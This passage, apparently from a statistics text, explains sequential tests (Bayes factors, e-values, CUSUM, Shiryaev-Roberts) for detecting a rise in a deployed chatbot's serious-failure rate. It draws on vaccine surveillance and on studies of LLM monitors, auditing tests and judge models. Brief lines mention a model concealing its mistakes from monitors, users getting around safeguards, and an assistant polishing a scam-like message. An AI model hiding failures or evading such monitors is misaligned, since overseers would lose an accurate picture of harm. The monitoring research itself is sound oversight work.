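For the five days above, the Bayes factor is 1.6, 5.3, 5.3, 10.1 and 19.6. Bu and colleagues list 10, 20 and 30 as the usual thresholds. The next table uses 19, for a reason explained below, and compares the totals that trigger each alarm with those for the ordinary 5% test and the 25-day MaxSPRT. The last row gives the chance that an acceptable model, with an RR of exactly 1, sets off the alarm within five daily looks.

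| Day | 5% test, no correction | Posterior 0.95, diffuse | Posterior 0.95, sceptical | Bayes factor 19 | MaxSPRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| 5 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| False alarm within 5 days | 8.4% | 6.4% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.2% |

The diffuse posterior rule is almost the same as the uncorrected test. As a and b shrink towards zero, the posterior probability that RR exceeds 1 becomes exactly 1 minus the p-value, so a threshold of 0.95 becomes the ordinary 5% test. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), who work on experimentation at Spotify, make the same point about software experiments in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*. They report that several commercial testing platforms offer flat or nearly flat priors by default. An AI company that monitors a launch with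 such a tool may wrongly think its Bayesian method protects against repeated looks.

### Whether repeated looks matter to a Bayesian

Many Bayesians would reply that no safeguard is necessary, because the posterior depends on the prior and the counts, not on how often anyone looked. An alarm goes off only when the posterior probability of a real excess is at least 95%. If the prior is right, then at least 95% of all alarms are true, however often the team checks and whenever it stops. *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?* (2023) takes this position. It proposes that trials control the probability that a positive finding is false, instead of the false-alarm rate for an ineffective drug. A posterior threshold controls that probability automatically.

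In *Optional stopping* (2014), Rouder used simulation to test whether stated posterior odds match the actual ones. Half of 40,000 simulated experiments had no effect and half had an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. Among the experiments with posterior odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect, 3,072 had no effect and 858 had one, a ratio of 3.6. The stated odds still matched the actual ones when experiments ran until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction, or until 25 observations.

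If the posterior probability is 94% today, its expected value after the next observation is also 94%, so an analyst can't count on getting it past 95% by collecting more data. Zhou and Ji (2021), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, report this argument from the statistician Donald Berry, which answers the charge that a patient analyst can always wait for the result they want.

This expectation averages over all the rates the analyst considers possible, but a company also wants to know what happens when the new model is no worse than the old one. If RR is exactly 1 and the prior is continuous, the posterior probability that RR is above 1 is certain to cross 0.95 eventually. The count fluctuates around its expected value, and the gap, measured in standard deviations, eventually exceeds any fixed limit. The prior's weight stays the same, so it matters less as data accumulate.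 Zhou and Ji calculated the false-alarm rate for a drug trial of 1,000 patients with a fairly wide prior. It was 5% with a single look, 17% with 10, 30% with 100 and 39% with 1,000.

Both claims are correct because they average over different things. A continuous prior gives zero probability to an RR of exactly 1, so the case in which a false alarm is certain doesn't affect the average. The diffuse prior starts with a 37% probability that the new model is worse. Under that prior, the alarm will go off at some point in at most 39% of launches, and at most one alarm in twenty will be false, so false alarms should affect fewer than 2% of launches. But this calculation treats an alarm about a model with an RR of 1.001 as true, and no company would want to roll that model back.

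### When the prior is not a real belief

The Bayesian guarantee therefore depends on whether anyone believes the prior. Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics*, simulated trials in which the investigators analyse the data with one prior and an outside reviewer judges the result with another. When the two priors matched and were of medium width, the odds that a claimed benefit was real fell from 90 to 1 with a single look to 19 to 1 with 500 looks, which is the 95% probability that the guarantee promises. The odds fall because a trial with constant looks stops just as the evidence reaches the threshold, while with few looks the evidence has usually passed it.

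The guarantee failed when the investigators and the reviewer had different priors. If the investigators used a very wide prior and the reviewer expected effects close to zero, the reviewer's odds that a claimed benefit was real fell from 19 to 1 with one look to 2.2 to 1 with 500 looks. The reviewer would then expect about three in ten claimed benefits to be false. An AI company and a regulator could easily have priors that differ in this way. Most model updates probably change the rate of serious failures only slightly, and a wide prior understates how likely such small changes are.

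De Heide and Grünwald (2017) make this the main point of their reply to Rouder, *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (published in a journal in 2020 as *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*). Rouder's simulations drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. De Heide and Grünwald repeated them with a single fixed effect that was plausible under the prior. The stated odds were then slightly wrong at a fixed sample size and badly wrong when the experiment stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1, overstating the evidence on average.

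De Heide and Grünwald also tested whether people believe their priors. A popular prior for the bias of a coin implies that extreme biases are much more likely than near-fairness. Anyone who believes it should accept a bet that pays 11 cents if the coin almost always lands the same way and costs a dollar if it is nearly fair. Most of the Bayesians they asked refused the bet, though all were willing to use the prior. The chatbot's diffuse prior would probably fail the same test, because it implies a 9.5% chance that the new model fails less than a tenth as often as the old one. They accept that someone who really holds the prior can stop whenever they like, but they object to default priors, which people choose for convenience.

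Rouder concedes something similar about models that are badly wrong. In one simulation, the true effect was zero, and the two hypotheses compared were a small positive effect and an equally small negative one. An analyst who kept sampling until the odds favoured the positive effect by 10 to 1 reached those odds much more often than one with a fixed sample. Rouder replies that odds between two wrong hypotheses contain no useful information. This is a fair defence of Bayes' rule, but it doesn't help a company that has just rolled back its model because of such odds.

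A company can also keep the posterior rule and adjust it until the false-alarm rate is acceptable. Zhou and Ji give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine trial, a Bayesian design with four planned interim analyses, whose designers chose thresholds that kept the overall false-alarm rate at 2.5%. A more sceptical prior also reduces false alarms. In simulations by Massonnaud and colleagues, a narrow prior around zero kept the rate at 4% even after 500 looks, but the trials detected a real effect only 70% of the time, compared with 93% under a wide prior. Both adjustments depend on the number of looks, so the company again needs a schedule.

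### A rule that holds for any number of looks

The Bayes factor against an RR of exactly 1 satisfies both sides without a schedule. Suppose the new model really does fail at the baseline rate. Each day's count x multiplies the Bayes factor by $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$, where $p_0$ is the probability of that count at the baseline rate and $p_1$ is its probability under the alternative as updated the evening before. Averaged over the counts that the baseline produces, the multiplier is

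$$\sum_x p_0(x)\,\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = \sum_x p_1(x) = 1$$

On average, then, the Bayes factor neither grows nor shrinks. Mathematicians call a process like this a *nonnegative martingale*. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar, plays only fair games and never goes into debt. Such a gambler can't have more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the chance were higher, the plan "play until I have 20 dollars, then stop" would be worth more than one dollar on average, and the games would not be fair. This is *Ville's inequality*, which goes back to Jean Ville's doctoral thesis of 1939:

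$$P\left(\text{BF ever reaches } 1/\alpha \mid RR = 1\right) \le \alpha$$

The limit on the probability of a false alarm, like the limit for Wald's test, doesn't depend on the number of looks. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves this for a test that stops as soon as the Bayes factor reaches 1/α. The limit still holds after averaging over a prior, because a mixture of alternatives is itself a single probability distribution.

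With even prior odds, an alarm set at a posterior probability of 0.95 goes off when the Bayes factor reaches 19. An acceptable model has at most a 1/19, or 5.3%, chance of setting it off, however long the monitoring lasts and even if the prior is wrong. If the prior is right, at least 95% of such alarms are true. In the running example, the alarm goes off on the fifth day, at a Bayes factor of 19.6 and a posterior probability of 95.1%.

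The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption of even prior odds. A company that gives the new model only a 10% chance of being worse needs a Bayes factor of 171 to reach a posterior probability of 0.95, which limits false alarms to 0.6%. A company that starts at 80% needs a Bayes factor of only 4.75, and the limit rises to 21%. Setting the threshold on the Bayes factor itself is safer because the prior odds then can't loosen the limit.

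A poor prior for the size of the excess can slow the alarm, but the limit still holds. If the company expects disasters and chooses a prior with a mean RR of 10, the alarm on the fifth day requires 22 failures instead of 20. Wald's test with RR fixed at 10 would require 41, and would clear the model at 20. Averaging over the prior does much better because a spread-out prior still gives some weight to a doubled rate.

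The guarantee also covers models that are safer than the baseline, as long as the prior for "worse" contains only values above 1. With enough traffic, a model with an RR of 1.05 will eventually set off the alarm. The alarm would be correct, but nobody would roll back a model for such a small excess. The company can avoid such alarms by testing against the highest rate it would tolerate. Raising the reference RR from 1 to 1.2 raises the fifth-day threshold from 20 failures to 23.

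The Bayes factor has two drawbacks. First, the baseline must be a known number. De Heide and Grünwald point out that a Bayes factor usually loses its protection when the null hypothesis has unknown parameters, and a baseline estimated from 20 old failures is an unknown parameter. Second, the Bayes factor is less sensitive to marginal problems. Schultzberg and Frånberg simulated tests with up to 1,000 observations per group. Rules with a planned schedule of 14 or 21 looks detected a real effect at least 99.6% of the time, while a Bayes factor that needed no schedule detected it 94.1% of the time. When the Bayes factor did stop, it needed slightly less data, 405 observations on average instead of 421 to 430. A company that knows how long it will monitor a model therefore loses some power by choosing the Bayes factor, but if it doesn't know, it gets a guarantee that MaxSPRT can't provide.

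### E-values and confidence sequences

The gambler's argument works not only for Bayes factors but for any *e-value*, a nonnegative statistic whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. A running series of such values is an *e-process*. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the underlying theorem, that the average is still at most 1 whenever the monitors choose to stop, even if they choose after seeing the data. An e-value of 20 is therefore equally strong evidence on a planned date and on the worst day of the month. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) argues the converse, that any efficient method with this property must use nonnegative martingales.

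Two teams that disagree about the prior can average their Bayes factors, since the average of two e-values is also an e-value. They can also change the alternative each morning based on earlier failures, provided they fix it before the day's count comes in. They can't compute several Bayes factors and report the largest, because that means choosing the alternative after seeing the data, as MaxSPRT does.

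The same mathematics produces *confidence sequences*. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) lists these and sequential tests as the main uses of e-processes. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each look, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true rate ratio. At each look, the monitors calculate the Bayes factor against each possible value of RR and keep the values for which it is below 20.

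With the full diffuse prior and 20 failures by the fifth day, the confidence sequence gives an interval from 0.91 to 3.74. An ordinary 95% credible interval, which contains 95% of the posterior probability, runs from 1.18 to 2.81 but is not protected against repeated looks. The confidence sequence still includes 1, although the alarm has just gone off, because it also covers departures below the baseline and so requires more evidence in each direction. If the model stayed in use and reached 100 failures by day 25, against 50 expected, the interval would narrow to between 1.40 and 2.75. The company could then rule out a small excess, which it could not do from the alarm alone.

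### The CDC comparison with MaxSPRT

Li, Stewart and Rose, statisticians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, made the most direct comparison with MaxSPRT in *A Bayesian Approach to Sequential Analysis in Post-licensure Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (2020). They simulated monitoring a vaccine over ten looks, with 50,000 new doses before each. They based the background rates on fever-related seizures in children, using 12.7 per 1,000 person-years, half that and double that, and counted events over the 8 days after each dose. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of background rate and true rate ratio.

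Their Bayesian rule used the gamma–Poisson update and raised an alarm when the narrowest interval containing 95% of the posterior lay entirely above 1. This requires a posterior probability of slightly more than 97.5% that RR exceeds 1. They tried five gamma priors, each peaking at an RR of 1, with variances from 0.1 to 5. The table gives their results for a prior variance of 1, with the Bayesian figure first and MaxSPRT second.

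| Background rate | Expected cases per look | False alarms | Missed at RR 1.2 | Missed at RR 1.5 | Average looks to alarm at RR 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.35 | 7 | 9.3% / 1.6% | 48% / 79% | 2.1% / 13.4% | 3.4 / 4.9 |
| 12.7 | 14 | 9.1% / 0.8% | 26% / 62% | 0.1% / 0.3% | 2.2 / 3.4 |
| 25.4 | 28 | 10.3% / 0.6% | 6% / 29% | 0% / 0% | 1.4 / 2.0 |

At a doubled rate, both methods detected every excess, and the Bayesian rule was at most about half a look faster. The prior mattered less than it did for the chatbot, because these simulations contain many more events. At the middle background rate, widening the prior from a variance of 0.1 to 5 raised false alarms from 5.5% to 9.6% but made little difference to the number of missed problems. For the chatbot, 7 expected failures take three and a half days, so the first row is like checking twice a week for five weeks. On that schedule, the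 Bayesian rule would detect an RR of 1.5 about five days sooner.

Most of that advantage probably comes from a looser threshold. The Bayesian rule gave a false alarm in about one simulation in ten. Ten uncorrected looks should produce roughly that rate, which is about half of Pocock's 19%, because his figure counts departures in both directions and this rule counts only one. MaxSPRT's false alarm rate was far below its nominal 5% because Li and colleagues looked only ten times but used the stricter critical values for continuous testing. Those values also made it miss more problems.

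Li and colleagues also tried a stricter version of the Bayesian rule, with a 97.5% interval. At the middle background rate, this lowered false alarms to 3% and missed 39% of the smallest excesses, compared with 62% for MaxSPRT. So a team that would otherwise apply the standard continuous-testing tables to occasional looks can miss fewer excesses with a Bayesian rule and keep false alarms below 5%. Li and colleagues defend the higher false-alarm rate of their main version by arguing that missing a serious side effect is as bad as investigating a false one, but they advise against the method where a strict limit on false alarms is essential, as in clinical trials.

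They then applied both methods to real data on seizures in young children after flu vaccination in the 2010–2011 season. The Bayesian rule raised an alarm in week 11, with 7 cases against 2.5 expected. MaxSPRT raised one in week 13, after about 33,000 more doses, with 15 cases against 4.1 expected. By week 27 there were 26 cases against 8.8 expected, so in this instance the earlier alarm was not due to a passing cluster. For the same counts, the Bayes factor from the chatbot example would have been 6.8 in week 11, 11 in week 12 and about 1,000 in week 13, so a threshold of 19 would have triggered an alarm in the same week as MaxSPRT.

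## Detecting a failure rate that rises after launch

The tests described so far check whether a model's failure rate has been too high since its release. But a model can start out acceptable and get worse. Users may find a new way around its safeguards, attackers may change their methods, or the company may connect it to a tool that lets it do more damage. Suppose the chatbot fails at the baseline rate for 30 days, and then someone publishes a prompt that doubles the rate.

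### Why the launch test responds so late

While the model is acceptable, the log likelihood ratio in Wald's test for a doubled rate falls by about 0.61 a day (2 × 0.69 − 2) and reaches about −18 on day 30. After the doubling it rises by 0.77 a day, so it takes about 28 days to get from −18 to the alarm boundary at 2.89. In that time the chatbot produces roughly 110 failures instead of 55.

Even this assumes that the company ignored the test's lower boundary. Otherwise, the company would normally have cleared the model in the first week and stopped monitoring it before day 30.

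The delay arises because the test compares a rate that doubled at launch with one that never doubled. This model's rate doubled after 30 good days, so neither hypothesis fits, and those 30 days are strong evidence against the first. The other launch tests are also delayed for this reason, but by less. If failures arrive at exactly their average rates, a 50-day MaxSPRT raises the alarm about 14 days after the doubling, and a Bayes factor with a threshold of 19 takes about 15 days.

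When the company knows the date of a possible change, such as the day it gave the chatbot web access, it can start a new launch test on that date. It needs a different method for changes that nobody announces.

### The CUSUM

The British statistician E. S. Page published the standard solution in 1954, the cumulative sum or *CUSUM*. It uses the same likelihood ratio as Wald's test but never lets the statistic fall below zero. For each new batch of traffic, with n failures and an expected count of μ, the monitors calculate

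$$S_{\text{new}} = \max\{0,\; S_{\text{old}} + n\ln(RR) - (RR-1)\,\mu\}$$

and raise an alarm when S reaches a threshold. S is always equal to the largest log likelihood ratio that any starting date would give, or zero if they are all negative. In effect, the monitors run a launch test from every past date at once and act on the most incriminating one. After 30 acceptable days S is usually close to zero, so a doubled failure rate doesn't have to make up for the good month.

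The CUSUM needs a higher threshold than Wald's test because each return to zero begins a new test that could raise a false alarm, and this continues for as long as the model is in use. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) cites a general result by Gary Lorden. If monitors start a new test at every time step, each with a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. Starting a new 5% test every day therefore guarantees an average of only 20 days before a false alarm.

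This average is called the *average run length*. It replaces the 5% false-alarm rate because a CUSUM that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm. The table gives exact averages for a CUSUM designed for RR = 2, assuming the team updates S after every failure and the rate rises while S is at zero. Updating S daily instead makes false alarms somewhat rarer but delays true alarms somewhat.

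| Threshold for S | Average time to a false alarm | Time to alarm at RR 1.5 | At RR 2 | At RR 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.89 (Wald's) | 30 days | 6.2 days | 2.8 days | 1.3 days |
| 5.21 | 1 year | 17 days | 5.8 days | 2.3 days |
| 7.49 | 10 years | 32 days | 8.7 days | 3.4 days |

With Wald's threshold, the company would face a false alarm about once a month. Raising the threshold to 5.21 would cut this to once a year, and the company would still detect a doubled failure rate in about 6 days, compared with 28 with the launch test. Raising it further, to allow one false alarm every ten years, would add only three days to that delay, because the average time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows linearly.

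A monitor with an average run length of a year has about an 8% chance of a false alarm in the first month and a 63% chance in the first year, because run lengths are roughly exponentially distributed. According to Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, this distribution holds for independent observations but not necessarily for dependent ones, where the average can be misleading. They suggest limiting the false-alarm probability within any window of a given length instead. That would be a sensible precaution for a chatbot whose failures arrive in bunches.

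Checking each day's count separately works less well than the CUSUM. If the alarm is set at 7 failures in a day, a chatbot with an acceptable failure rate sets it off about once every 220 days, and a chatbot whose rate has doubled takes an average of 9 days to set it off. Walter Shewhart's original control charts work this way. They use only the current measurement, so they can be very slow to detect small changes (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*).

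George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay among all rules with at least the same average run length. The worst case covers both the date of the change and the data before it. The proof assumes independent observations and known failure rates before and after the change. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky consider the worst-case criterion too pessimistic for practical use, but no rule can have the shortest average delay for every possible date of change.

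The company still has to choose an RR, and a poor choice delays detection, as the column for RR 1.5 shows. *Adaptive Poisson disorder problem* instead treats the new rate as random, with its own prior, which suits a company that can't predict how bad a future change will be. The ordinary CUSUM is much easier to run. Surgical teams use it widely, according to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, and free software can calculate average run lengths for Poisson counts. In *Compute ARLs of Poisson CUSUM control charts*, Knoth documents one such program, which follows a method J. M. Lucas published in 1985.

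### Shiryaev's rule

Albert Shiryaev worked out the Bayesian version in the early 1960s. The prior here is about the date of the change. In its simplest form, if the rate has not yet risen, there is a fixed probability ρ that it rises on the next day. The monitors keep track of p, the posterior probability that the change has already happened, and update it in two steps:

$$\tilde p = p + (1-p)\,\rho, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \frac{\tilde p\,L}{\tilde p\,L + (1-\tilde p)}, \qquad L = RR^{\,n}e^{-(RR-1)\mu}$$

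The first step allows for a change since the last check. The second applies Bayes' rule, where L is the likelihood ratio of the new day's count. The alarm goes off when p reaches a threshold.

The chatbot example uses ρ = 1%, so the company expects a change after about 100 days. In the table, there are exactly 2 failures a day for 30 days, followed by the counts shown. The table also includes the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, explained below.

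| Day after the doubling | Failures | Launch test | CUSUM | Shiryaev's probability | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −17.6 | 0.8 | 5% | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | −16.2 | 2.2 | 20% | 25 |
| 3 | 3 | −16.1 | 2.3 | 22% | 28 |
| 4 | 4 | −15.3 | 3.1 | 40% | 63 |
| 5 | 4 | −14.5 | 3.9 | 59% | 138 |
| 6 | 4 | −13.8 | 4.6 | 76% | 300 |
| 7 | 4 | −13.0 | 5.4 | 88% | 653 |
| 8 | 4 | −12.2 | 6.2 | 94% | 1,415 |
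| 9 | 4 | −11.5 | 7.0 | 97% | 3,066 |

The CUSUM with a threshold of 5.21 raises the alarm on day 7, and Shiryaev's rule with a threshold of 95% raises it on day 9.

In Shiryaev's framework, a false alarm is one raised before the change, and its probability is averaged over the prior. Raising the alarm when p ≥ 0.95 keeps that probability at or below 5%. Shiryaev proved that if the threshold makes the false-alarm probability exactly equal to the chosen limit, no other rule within the limit has a shorter average delay. The theorem requires independent observations, known rates and a correct prior.

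Veeravalli and Banerjee also give a formula for the average delay, |ln α| / (D + |ln(1 − ρ)|), where α is the false-alarm probability and D is the average daily rise in the log likelihood ratio after the change. For the chatbot it gives 3.8 days, less than half the delay in the table. The formula is accurate only when α is very small, because it leaves out the time needed to overcome the low prior probability of a change. That time matters a great deal when α is 5%.

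The prior is the difficult part in practice. A company might estimate ρ from how often its earlier models got worse, but an attacker who waits for a holiday weekend doesn't follow a geometric distribution. If ρ shrinks towards zero and the statistic is rescaled to stop it vanishing, Shiryaev's rule turns into the *Shiryaev–Roberts* rule, which needs no prior:

$$R_{\text{new}} = (1 + R_{\text{old}})\,L$$

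While the model is acceptable, L averages 1, so R grows by an average of 1 a day. R therefore takes at least A days on average to reach a threshold of A. A company that wants an average of at least a year between false alarms can set A = 365 without further calculation. With that threshold, the alarm in the example goes off on day 7, the same day as the CUSUM alarm.

Polunchenko and Tartakovsky report that Shiryaev–Roberts is also optimal in one setting. If monitors restart the statistic after every false alarm, and the real change comes only after many false alarms, the rule has the shortest average detection delay for a given average run length. They recommend this approach for detecting computer intrusions, and a chatbot in service for years is in a similar position. For a doubled failure rate, though, choosing between the two rules matters much less than replacing the launch test with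 either of them.

### Monitoring deployed models for harmful change

Research on machine-learning models has mostly avoided methods that assume a known error distribution, because a model's errors rarely follow one. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a monitor to raise an alarm only when the error rate has risen by more than a set tolerance, and not when the data change harmlessly. Before deployment, the monitor calculates an upper confidence limit for the error rate on labelled test data. After deployment, it computes a confidence sequence for the error rate in use and raises an alarm when the sequence's lower limit exceeds the earlier upper limit plus the tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two limits' error probabilities. In their test on corrupted images of handwritten digits, only one type of corruption, which shifted and distorted the digits,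 consistently triggered the alarm.

But if conditions keep changing, this monitor tracks the average error rate since deployment, so it has the same weakness as the launch test. Suppose the chatbot's tolerance is 1.5 times the baseline rate. If the error rate doubles after 30 days at the baseline rate, the average since launch takes another 30 days to reach that level, even if the company measures it perfectly.

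*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the current risk instead. Its statistic is an e-process, like the gambler's wealth described earlier. Each observed loss z multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(z − ε), where ε is the highest acceptable expected loss and λ is the size of the bet. The usual limit on false alarms holds however the data shift, but a long safe period can use up most of the wealth unless the bets stay small. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) treats the date of the change as unknown from the start, as the CUSUM does, and its expected detection delay is shorter when the risk rises more.

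All of these methods need someone to label the outputs as right or wrong. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduced this work by having a second model label most of the data and using a few true labels to correct its bias. They tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, with one true label and 15 automatic ones at each step. From step 200 they added questions that the model could not answer, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 on average, a long delay of 220 steps and only 30 steps sooner than with Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. Better labelling models brought the average alarm forward, to step 450 for GPT-4.1. The false-alarm rate stayed below its target, but the default target in these experiments was 25%, far looser than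 the 5% in the running example.

A company or regulator can also test the model directly, without waiting for users' conversations. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) send the same prompts to the current model and an approved earlier version, score both sets of answers, and bet on a difference between the scores. A tolerance setting lets small changes pass. They fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, producing ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. Larger changes usually took only hundreds of prompts to detect. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5%, but with 24 repetitions per model, that means at most one false alarm per model.

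This test would suit a regulator who suspects that a company has quietly altered an approved model. It would not detect a change in users or attacks, because the auditor chooses the prompts. It is also unsuitable for very rare failures unless the auditor uses prompts designed to provoke them. At the chatbot's baseline rate, 2,000 ordinary conversations would contain an average of 0.004 serious failures.

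Research on language models has begun to use these change-detection rules. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) used CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts as baselines in simulations, and gave both the true error rate after the change, which a real team would not know. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B, its own monitor completely separated harmful changes from harmless ones with a 5% false-alarm allowance. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies a CUSUM within a single answer to find where the model starts making things up. It calculates that no detector can have an average delay below about 1.3 tokens (words or word fragments) at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) monitors individual conversations and measures delay as the fraction of steps completed before a correct alarm. Monitors that work within one answer or conversation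 could stop a bad answer before the user has read it, but the company can't use them to tell whether bad answers have become more common.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes change detection as a general framework for monitoring these models, but notes that each interaction may depend on earlier ones. It also cites work on groups of AI agents that learn and drift after deployment, for which a fixed baseline may be inadequate. A chatbot that receives small weekly updates has a similar problem. If some updates make users report more failures without making the model more dangerous, a CUSUM with a baseline set before those updates will eventually raise an alarm.

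## How missed, false and late reports distort the alarm

The calculations so far assume that the company detects every failure, records it the same day and never mistakes a harmless conversation for a failure. Real monitoring falls short in all three ways. A stopping rule can't correct for this by itself, because it uses only the number of reports.

### Missed failures

The *detection probability*, π, is the chance that a failure enters the monitored count. If the company detects each failure independently, the count still follows a Poisson distribution, but its mean falls from RR × μ to π × RR × μ. How this affects the alarm depends on how the company measured its baseline.

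Suppose π is 0.3 and the company measured the baseline with the same monitoring system. It recorded 0.6 of the 2 failures that occurred per million conversations with the old model, so it now expects to record 0.6 a day. If the failure rate doubles, it records 1.2 a day. The ratio is still 2 and the thresholds keep their false-alarm rates, but the test is slower. Wald's test needs an average of 6.2 expected failures to detect a doubled rate, which takes about 10 days at 0.6 a day instead of 3 days at 2 a day. Users suffer about 41 serious failures in that time instead of 12. For the 25-day MaxSPRT, the average time to alarm rises from 4.2 days to 14, and the surveillance period lengthens to 83 days.

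Leite, Thomas and Andrews (2017) use the same reasoning in *Implementing near real-time vaccine safety surveillance using the Clinical Practice Research Datalink*. Their British database of family doctors' records misses many cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, but they argue that if it always misses the same share, the only effect is a loss of statistical power.

The outcome is much worse if the baseline came from thorough testing before launch. The company expects 2 failures a day, but its monitoring detects only 1.2 of the 4 that a bad model produces, so a doubled failure rate appears as 0.6 times the baseline. Wald's statistic falls by about 1.2 a day, so the test clears the bad model in about two days, and the chance that it raises an alarm first is below 0.2%. MaxSPRT can't clear a model, but it will almost certainly not raise an alarm at any point in the surveillance period. The true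 failure rate would have to reach 3.3 times the baseline for monitoring to detect the expected 2 failures a day.

Both cases follow from one formula:

$$\text{apparent rate ratio} = RR \times \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{\pi_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Vaccine researchers have measured π for some reactions by comparing voluntary reports with medical records. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 2020) reports that this voluntary American system captured 13% to 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, and 12% to 64% of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, depending on the vaccine. Severe reactions are much more likely to be reported. An earlier study cited in the paper found that the system captured 68% of polio cases caused by the oral vaccine, but under 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.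 At a π of 13%, Wald's test would need about 24 days to detect a doubled failure rate in the chatbot, compared with about 4 days at 76%.

The estimates of π are uncertain. The 64% figure for Guillain-Barré syndrome relies on a true rate calculated from a single case in 2.8 million doses. Detection can also differ between groups who receive the same product. After the 2009 swine flu vaccine, the system captured an estimated 55% of Guillain-Barré cases among men in the US military, which had its own reporting policy, and 15% among civilian men of the same ages. A chatbot's business customers and casual users probably also differ in how often they report failures, so a change in who uses the model could change the apparent failure rate.

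### How AI failures in use are found

Many people who receive a harmful answer never report it, and some don't know that anything went wrong. AI companies have therefore begun to use other models to search conversations for unreported failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one such method at OpenAI. Reasoning models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether the assistant caused it. The method uses only conversations from users whose settings allow it.

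Users had pointed out some of the failures. In one case the assistant wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, which became clear only when the user ran it and complained. Other failures were less obvious, and a few seemed imperceptible to the users. The judge caught one partly by luck. The assistant had polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams, and the judge flagged the conversation because the message expressed distress.

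Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. That is useful for deciding where to look, but it implies a low π. If the mood worsened in 10% of conversations, and these had twice the violation rate of the rest, they would contain only 18% of all violations. A search limited to them could never have a π above 0.18. (The 10% is an invented figure, and the link with mood may well be stronger for serious failures.)

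Sheahan also compared three generations of judge on a set of test conversations labelled by experts. GPT-5 found more of the real problems than o3, and o3 found more than o1, which was only about a year old at the time. The test set contained more failures than normal traffic, so the scores don't give a value of π for real use, but they suggest that π can change substantially within a year if the company buys or builds a better judge. π may also fall if the model conceals its mistakes.

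### When detection changes

Suppose the company upgrades its judge on launch day, raising π, the share of failures it detects, from 0.3 to 0.6, and the new chatbot is as safe as the old one. The monitors expect 0.6 failures a day and find 1.2. The effect on the test is the same as if the failure rate had doubled, so Wald's rule will raise a false alarm about 90% of the time, typically within two weeks. The 5% limit on false alarms applies when the *detected* failure rate is unchanged.

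In the Vaccine Safety Datalink's 2003 trial on old records, researchers wanted to check that the system would recognise the newer acellular whooping-cough vaccine as safer than the whole-cell vaccine it had replaced. According to Davis, the trial showed the opposite, with more seizures after the newer vaccine. Recorded seizures had been rising over time, most likely because the health plans had improved their data collection, and the newer vaccine was in use later, when more seizures were being recorded. The expected difference appeared only after the researchers controlled for this trend.

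Publicity can change the number of reports much faster. In 2017, New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the adverse reaction reports that followed. There were 6 a month before any news coverage and an average of 25.5 a month after newspaper stories. From August 2018 to March 2019, reports averaged 79 a month in the four months with television coverage and 6 a month in the four without it, although the drug had not changed. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts had mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24.

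MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice or experience more of them. Some of the extra reports may therefore describe real suffering that the coverage caused. Similarly, a news story about a chatbot could prompt users to report failures they had previously ignored. It could also cause new ones if it described a way around the safeguards and some readers tried it.

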